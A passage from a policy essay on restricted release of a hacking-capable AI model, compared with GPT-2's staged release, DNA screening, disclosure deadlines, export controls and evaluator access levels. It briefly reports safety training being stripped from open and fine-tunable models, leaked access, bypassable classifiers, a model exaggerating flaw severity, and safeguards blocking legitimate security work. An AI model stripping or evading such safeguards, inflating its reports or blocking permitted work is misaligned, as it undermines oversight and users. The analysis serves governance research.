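There is good evidence that the reports strained maintainers. Several told Anthropic that they had very little capacity left, and some asked it to slow down. Volunteers were already receiving many poor AI-written bug reports. Anthropic's careful reviews were meant to avoid adding to that problem, but 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went directly to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. On average, each project received seven to eight reports and patched fewer than one.

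The strain on maintainers came from scanning their code faster than they could repair it, so the restriction is not to blame for all of it. The restriction let one company control the flow of reports. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, maintainers would probably have received far more reports, many from people who hadn't checked them. Anthropic could have reduced the strain by paying for more repairs at the start, and it later moved in that direction with its fund for open-source security.

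The harm to defenders left off the list is much less certain. It is reasonable to think that exclusion harmed them, but no one has counted the attacks that excluded hospitals or banks suffered and could have prevented with Mythos Preview.

Some evidence suggests that exclusion mattered less for finding flaws. AISLE, which had been using a mix of other models since 2025, says outsiders have validated over 180 of the flaws it has catalogued, across more than 30 projects. It also cites a University of California, Berkeley, scoreboard that ranks it first in three of eight categories. AISLE has an interest in showing that customers don't need Mythos, but anyone can check the public records it uses for its comparison. Mozilla advises developers to start with the models they can already get.

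Claims about the effect on competition also rest mostly on argument. Palo Alto Networks, a security company and launch partner, released an update with more than five times its usual number of patches. Its customers got a safer product, while competitors outside the program had to look for their own flaws with weaker tools. This plausibly gives a large firm an advantage, but nobody has shown that customers switched suppliers because of it. Fort worries more broadly that the publicity around Mythos could discourage organisations from using tools they already have and leave an important defence dependent on a single provider.

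Some of these drawbacks might have arisen without any security policy. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report in which several people with knowledge of the matter said Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. This is better evidence of a shortage than Anthropic's rapid growth, although the sources are anonymous. If the sources are right, many defenders would have had to wait for Mythos Preview even if Anthropic had considered it safe.

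Safeguards on the public models also interrupted legitimate security work. Users' complaints show that this happened, but not how much work security teams lost.

### Why a comparison case matters

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, or to no one. A fall in attacks after the launch wouldn't prove that restricting access had worked, because defenders also changed their methods and spent more on security.

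Comparing partners with similar organisations outside the program would help. Suppose serious break-ins fell from 40 to 30 over six months at partners, and from 40 to 36 at the similar organisations. The fall of four outside the program is a rough estimate of what would have happened at partners anyway, so the program might account for the other six. This comparison could still mislead, because Anthropic chose partners for their importance, and important organisations may have been improving faster already.

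A lottery would fix that problem. If 300 equally qualified organisations apply and the provider can admit only 150 in June, it could draw lots and admit the rest in September. Any large difference between the groups over the summer would then probably be due to the model. Half of the applicants have to wait anyway, though it may seem callous to make a power company wait because of a draw. The lottery would measure only what access is worth to defenders. It couldn't show how many attacks the restriction prevented by keeping the model from criminals, because both groups benefit from that.

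How often other people independently find the same flaws is a clue that is easier to obtain. Garrity noticed several cases where a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report, and another where AISLE had supplied a fix for an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic reported it. If such independent discovery is common, attackers could probably have found the flaws too, so fixing them was urgent, but defenders could have done it without Mythos Preview. If it is rare, the model found flaws that others couldn't, and the fixes will matter most once attackers have an equally good model.

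### Figures that providers should publish

Anthropic's dashboard improved after its first weeks. In June, Garrity complained that it showed only 27 fixed findings and left out the FreeBSD flaw from the launch announcement. By November it listed that flaw and many others. It also included 7,349 cryptographic hashes of findings, like those Anthropic first published in April. Several figures would make it easier to judge this restricted release and the next one:

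- **Patches by partners.** Anthropic reported over 10,000 serious flaws in partners' software but no total for how many they had fixed. An overall number wouldn't reveal any individual flaw.
- **Waiting times.** The provider should give the typical time from discovery to report and from report to patch, for each level of severity. This would show whether reviewers or maintainers need more help.
- **Installation.** Many software makers can see how many users have updated. Even a rough share after 30 days would be more informative than another count of patches.
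- **Independent discoveries.** The dashboard already marks duplicates among Anthropic's own findings. It could also count the flaws that somebody else found first.
- **Reasons for severity ratings.** Garrity wants the measurements behind each rating, because the model tends to exaggerate and outsiders can't tell why.
- **Applications and refusals.** Totals by country, type and size of organisation would show whether large firms really get in more easily.
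- **Blocked security work.** The provider could have people review a sample of blocked requests and publish the share that turned out to be harmless.
- **Comparable models.** Before the launch, the provider should name the tests that would show a rival has caught up, then report the date when a model available without approval passes them.

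## How other dual-use capabilities have been released

Governments, companies and scientists have restricted other dual-use capabilities, including strong encryption, hacking tools and synthetic DNA. Some of these restrictions lasted for years or decades, so there is more evidence of how the capabilities spread despite them and why they ended than there is for restrictions on AI agents.

### GPT-2 in 2019

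GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. OpenAI had trained the model in four sizes. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI published the smallest first because larger models tend to write better. According to the paper, OpenAI then used what it learned from each size to decide about the next.

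| Month (2019) | Size published, in parameters (weights) | Published alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

The May samples let researchers start building detectors for the largest model's writing six months before anyone could download the model.

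Between releases, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums known for spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no evidence that any of them had done so. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to understand little about the technology. OpenAI couldn't monitor skilled groups such as state agencies nearly as well, and it knew several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models.

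Four research institutions also studied the model under negotiated agreements. Researchers at Cornell University reported that larger models wrote text that was harder to tell from a human's, but that the gains shrank as size increased, which made the final stage of the release less worrying.

Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish his version, but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to prove it could be done. OpenAI concluded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy because motivated people could reproduce its results.

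When OpenAI released the largest GPT-2 model, it cited the useful applications people had built with GPT-2, such as code completion, and the minimal evidence of planned misuse. Solaiman and colleagues thought staged release mainly affected attackers with low or moderate skills.

Nobody knows whether the nine-month staged release prevented any harm. Attackers may have ignored GPT-2 because it was of little use to them, in which case OpenAI could have published all four sizes in February. Monitoring forums was also a weak test of the largest model, since people who ignore a poor text generator might take more interest in a good one. OpenAI listed the factors that had given it confidence but set no threshold for any of them, and AI companies still did this in 2026.

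OpenAI also learned that negotiating separately with each partner took a lot of work. Solaiman and colleagues suggested vetting participants once and then giving them several models under the same terms. Anthropic's cyber program now does something similar by adding new models to each tier as they come out. Solaiman and colleagues also warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely. In April 2026, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

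### Why nobody can recall published weights

Every step of the GPT-2 release was permanent. If OpenAI had discovered in June that a spam gang was using the 355-million-parameter version, it could have withheld the next size, but the gang would have kept the version it had.

Toby Shevlane described an alternative to open release in a 2022 paper on structured access. The developer can limit what people do with the model and stop them from copying or altering it. The second control protects the first, because a user with an altered copy can ignore those limits.

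*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) uses Shevlane's account to list what a developer can do after releasing a hosted model: monitor use, slow down or cut off a customer, improve the safeguards, investigate abuse and retire the model. The developer can't do any of these things to a downloaded copy.

Safety tests also become less informative once a model's weights are public, because the original might pass a test that altered copies would fail. In one experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Other researchers removed protections from a closed model by using a service that lets customers train it further, but the provider could have detected the attempt and closed the account.

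Hosted access is only partly reversible. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours in June 2026, but it couldn't have recalled an exploit that a user had saved or a competing model trained on Fable's answers.

Hosting also offers no protection if the weights leak. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 before publishing the weights, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that the weights leaked after 12 days. The paper also says that serious research into a model's social effects takes at least weeks, and sometimes years, so the leak left very little time for it.

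Toh and Jain conclude that the most capable models should never be downloadable, and that an independent body should decide which models those are. They accept that open weights have benefits, such as letting people run a model privately and adapt it to neglected languages. But their plan would need every developer with a comparable model to cooperate, and China's open-weight developers have shown no sign that they will stop releasing weights.

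### Approving biologists

Anthropic restricts its models' help with biology as well as hacking. In September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but it was not certain.

Scientists can apply to have fewer requests blocked through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which is separate from the cyber program and also includes Mythos 5.2. OpenAI announced a similar program, the Life Science Research Special Access Program, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It offered vetted customers more detailed answers to dual-use questions but still aimed to block help with weapons. OpenAI said it would consider each applicant's biosafety and security controls and need for access.

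A 2026 case shows how hard this vetting can be. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have* (Ortutay, 2026) describes a user who asked Claude for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Anthropic's systems blocked the request. *Anthropic Says It Shut Down Several Efforts to Use Claude to* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a foreign military laboratory was behind one of the disrupted projects, apparently this one. According to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Says It Blocked Possible Efforts to Build Biological Weapons* (2026), Anthropic couldn't tell whether the scientists' research was legitimate.

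An identity check would probably not have helped, because a scientist who applies for grants usually has an employer, a laboratory and a list of publications. In cybersecurity, Anthropic accepts similar evidence as a good reason to approve an applicant.

Permission is also easier to establish in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can produce a letter from the system's owner, but a virus such as chikungunya has no owner to authorize the work, and the same experiment might contribute to a vaccine or a weapon. Extra time helps defenders less in biology. Developers take about two weeks on average to patch a serious software flaw, whereas a new vaccine can take years. A six-month head start might let a software company repair its product, but it wouldn't protect a population from a new virus, so restrictions on biological capabilities have no obvious end date.

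Biological misuse is easier to guard against in some ways, however. An exploit can do damage as soon as the model has written it, but someone with instructions for growing a virus still needs equipment, materials and practical skill. Many universities also have biosafety committees that review risky experiments before they start. A provider could ask for the committee's approval of the specific project, which would be more informative than proof of identity. This wouldn't stop a government laboratory from developing a weapon with its own committee's approval.

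### Biological design models

Developers often publish the weights of AI models that design proteins or DNA sequences. One precaution is to limit what the model learns. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, excluded viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. This doesn't require vetting users, but anyone with the weights can try to train the model on the missing data.

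The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biosecurity, has promoted managed access, in which developers check users more carefully as a tool's risks increase. This makes sense in principle, but a five-person university group can't run a verification department.

An outside organisation could do the vetting instead. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers published a study of how AI-designed versions of toxins could evade the screening of DNA orders. They gave the most sensitive data to IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, and it decides which researchers get access. The organisation vetting applicants therefore doesn't sell the product or compete with them.

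### Screening DNA orders

Someone who designs a dangerous sequence on a computer usually has to buy the DNA, which gives suppliers a second chance to stop them. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, check both the sequence and the customer. Software compares each order with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an expert reviews the order, and the company may ask what the DNA is for or refuse to make it.

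The companies keep screening orders from established customers. Anthropic's cyber program similarly keeps some activities off limits in every tier.

The main weakness of screening is that a refused customer can try another supplier. The US government's first screening guidance, from 2010, was voluntary. In a test that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology made public in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. A strict AI provider has the same problem if a competitor sells an equally capable model to anyone.

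Customer checks also can't resolve disagreements about legitimate science. In 2017, a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from DNA it had ordered by mail. The researchers were well known, so a supplier would have had little reason to doubt who they were. They wanted to develop a safer vaccine, but critics objected that the work showed others how to rebuild smallpox.

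### The 90-day deadline for software flaws

Security researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker privately and wait for a fix before they publish, a practice called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days to fix a flaw, or seven if attackers are already using it. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days so that users can install the update. If the maker misses the deadline, Project Zero publishes the details.

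The deadline exists because some companies used to leave reported flaws unrepaired for months or years. It makes the maker, the only party that can fix the flaw, bear the consequences of delay.

Strict deadlines can also hurt users. In January 2015, Google published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft complained that this put its customers at risk for the sake of a rule. The next month, Google kept its 90-day deadline but added a grace period of up to 14 days for software makers whose fix was nearly ready.

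At least 60% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May 22, 2026 still had no known patch in early November. Project Zero's rule, applied rigidly, would have made more than 900 of these flaws public. The deadline was designed for a small expert team reporting to companies with paid engineers, and it is much less suited to large numbers of reports sent to volunteers.

A provider of a restricted model could still borrow the idea of a deadline by committing to either open the model by a set date or explain the delay. Requiring an explanation would harm nobody, whereas opening the model automatically would be reckless if its safeguards weren't ready.

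### Vetting the buyers of hacking tools

Penetration testers have long used commercial software that would be just as useful to criminals. The best-known example is Cobalt Strike, which imitates what an intruder does after breaking into a network. Its maker, now called Fortra, vets buyers before selling them a licence.

Criminals still obtained Cobalt Strike, largely by using cracked copies with the licence checks removed. In 2023, Microsoft linked the ransomware families associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Microsoft and Fortra obtained a US court order that year to disrupt the servers criminals were using. In June 2024, a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency flagged 690 internet addresses, and service providers took 593 of them offline within a week. Fortra later reported that the number of unauthorised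 copies it could see had fallen by 80% over two years, a success that required courts and police in several countries.

In 2022, the security researcher Vitali Kremez reported that former members of the Conti ransomware gang had set up fake American companies to pass the licence checks for Brute Ratel, a competing tool. This failure is more relevant to AI companies than cracked copies are, because hosting a model prevents cracked copies but doesn't stop fake companies from applying for access. Anthropic's evidence requirements for small testing firms seem well designed to stop this trick, though a patient gang could get around them by buying a real firm.

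### Encryption and computer chips

Governments have also tried to control technology with published numerical limits. In the 1990s, the United States regulated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies could generally export mass-market software with 40-bit keys, but longer keys usually required a licence. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one.

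The key-length limit in US export rules made clear which encryption products companies could sell abroad, but faster computers soon made it obsolete. In 1995, a French researcher broke the 40-bit encryption in Netscape's web browser in eight days with ordinary workstations. Supporters of PGP, a free encryption program, got around the export rules by publishing its source code as a book. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption, so the limits cost American companies business without keeping the technology from foreigners. The US government lifted most export restrictions on consumer encryption products in January 2000.

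The restriction caused harm long afterwards. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys from the export era and an attacker could trick some browsers into using them. The weaker model that answers Fable 5.1's blocked requests created a similar weakness in Anthropic's attack tests.

A different problem with chip controls was that a manufacturer could avoid them by reducing one specification. In October 2022, the US government restricted exports to China of chips that reached limits on both computing performance and the speed of data transfer to other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached the second limit of 600 gigabytes per second. The company soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had much the same computing performance but transferred 400 gigabytes per second. A year later, the government replaced the data transfer limit with measures of computing performance,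 which brought the A800 under the controls.

This is the usual argument for keeping a threshold secret, as the government did with the hacking threshold under the June 2026 executive order. But because the chip rule was published, outsiders could see the loophole and argue about how to close it, whereas a secret rule may have loopholes that only the regulated companies know about.

Published thresholds are harder to apply to AI models than to keys or chips, which engineers can measure exactly. A model's measured hacking ability depends on the test, the number of attempts and the tools the model has. Only a few test runs separated GPT-5.3-Codex from its predecessor on one of OpenAI's thresholds. This supports De Mooy's proposal to use a published threshold only to choose which models to examine more closely.

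### Access for outside evaluators

Outside evaluators test a model for dangerous abilities, ideally before its release. A few teams are enough, but they need access with fewer safeguards than any other users, because a refusal can hide what the model can do.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

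| Level | What evaluators can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question versions without refusal training, turn off classifiers, read the model's reasoning | The model's standing instructions, risky topics in its training data, how its filters work and perform | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Train it on their own data, see the probability of each possible output, see how classifiers respond | Tool settings, detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | Significant jumps in ability |
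| AL3 | Examine and change its internal workings, test the classifiers separately | Full internal test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, filter thresholds | Very large jumps, or releases that depend on the result |

The probabilities in AL2 let an evaluator find rare dangerous answers that repeated questioning can miss. Suppose a question has a one-word dangerous answer, which the model gives 0.1% of the time. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it and might conclude that the model doesn't know it. With AL2, the evaluator can read the 0.1% directly. This matters because an attacker who asks 5,000 times would get the answer about five times.

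All three levels give evaluators at least 20 business days, which the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues match AL1 to the code's "best practice" standard, but developers have often given evaluators much less time than that. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, which Charnock and colleagues say is usually enough to find only obvious problems.

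Four weeks is a long delay for a company that releases a new model every two months. Evaluators could limit the extra delay by working during the US government's own review.

An evaluator with deeper access could misuse a version without safeguards, leak a way to bypass the classifiers, or use the output probabilities to infer details of the model's design. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these risks with expiring accounts, logs of evaluators' activity, and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's servers. They consider AL2 clearly feasible today. AL3 is more speculative, since no outside evaluator appeared to have tested a closed model with that kind of access when they wrote. Their levels are based on public information and their own reading of the European code, so a regulator might define them differently.

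AL2 seems a reasonable minimum for any model that a company considers too dangerous to sell without approval. The company already trusts hundreds of customers with the model, so a handful of evaluators would add little risk.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who decides | What they withhold | How long | Can they reverse a release? | What ended the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos-class models | Anthropic, with government involvement | Hacking help with fewer blocks | Since April 2026 | Yes, except for what users have saved | Continues, with wider access |
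| GPT-2 | OpenAI | Larger versions | Nine months | No | Little sign of misuse, and copies by others |
| Biology access | Anthropic and OpenAI | Detailed dual-use answers | No end date | Yes, except for what users have learned | Continues |
| DNA orders | Suppliers | Dangerous sequences | No end date | No, once the DNA has shipped | Continues |
| Software flaws | Whoever finds the flaw | Technical details | Usually 90 days, plus 30 after a timely fix | No | A fix or the deadline |
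| Cobalt Strike | Fortra, within export law | The software | No end date | Partly, through courts and police | Continues, despite cracked copies |
| Encryption | US government | Exports with long keys | Decades | No | Foreign competition, faster computers and lost sales |
| AI chips | US government | Exports of fast chips | Since 2022 | No, once the chips have shipped | Continues, with changing limits |
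| Evaluator access | Developers | Unprotected versions and internal information | Varies by model | Mostly | No general end |

Of these cases, only the disclosure of software flaws has a published end date. The deadline works because everyone knows it before the disclosure period begins, so a software maker can't claim in the third month that it needs a year. OpenAI decided on each step of GPT-2's release as it went, although the schedule looks orderly in hindsight.

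Criteria for getting access are more common than criteria for ending restrictions. Anthropic publishes the evidence that security testers need to provide, and export rules specify which chips need a licence. Encryption exporters knew the permitted key length, but no rule specified how weak 40-bit keys had to become before the government would raise the limit. The government changed its policy only after years of complaints and lost sales.

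An AI company can close an account on a hosted model in seconds, whereas a DNA supplier can't recall a shipment and Fortra can't easily disable a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike. This makes a good case for widening access in small steps and correcting mistakes quickly, at least in cybersecurity. The case is weaker in biology, where a single answer might do lasting harm.

Independent oversight is the rarest of these features. Courts reviewed the encryption rules after Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish an encryption program, sued the government. He won rulings that its licensing system violated free speech. The June 2026 executive order and the AI companies' own programs include no comparable outside check.

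*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. The board was meant to include people a developer might overlook, and to reassure auditors that they wouldn't lose access for publishing unflattering results. IBBIS already does a small version of this job for biological data. A board for cyber models would need more staff and have to decide faster, since Anthropic aims to answer its simplest applications in two days. It could start with appeals and evaluator access, where there are fewer cases and the developer's interests are most likely to affect the decision.
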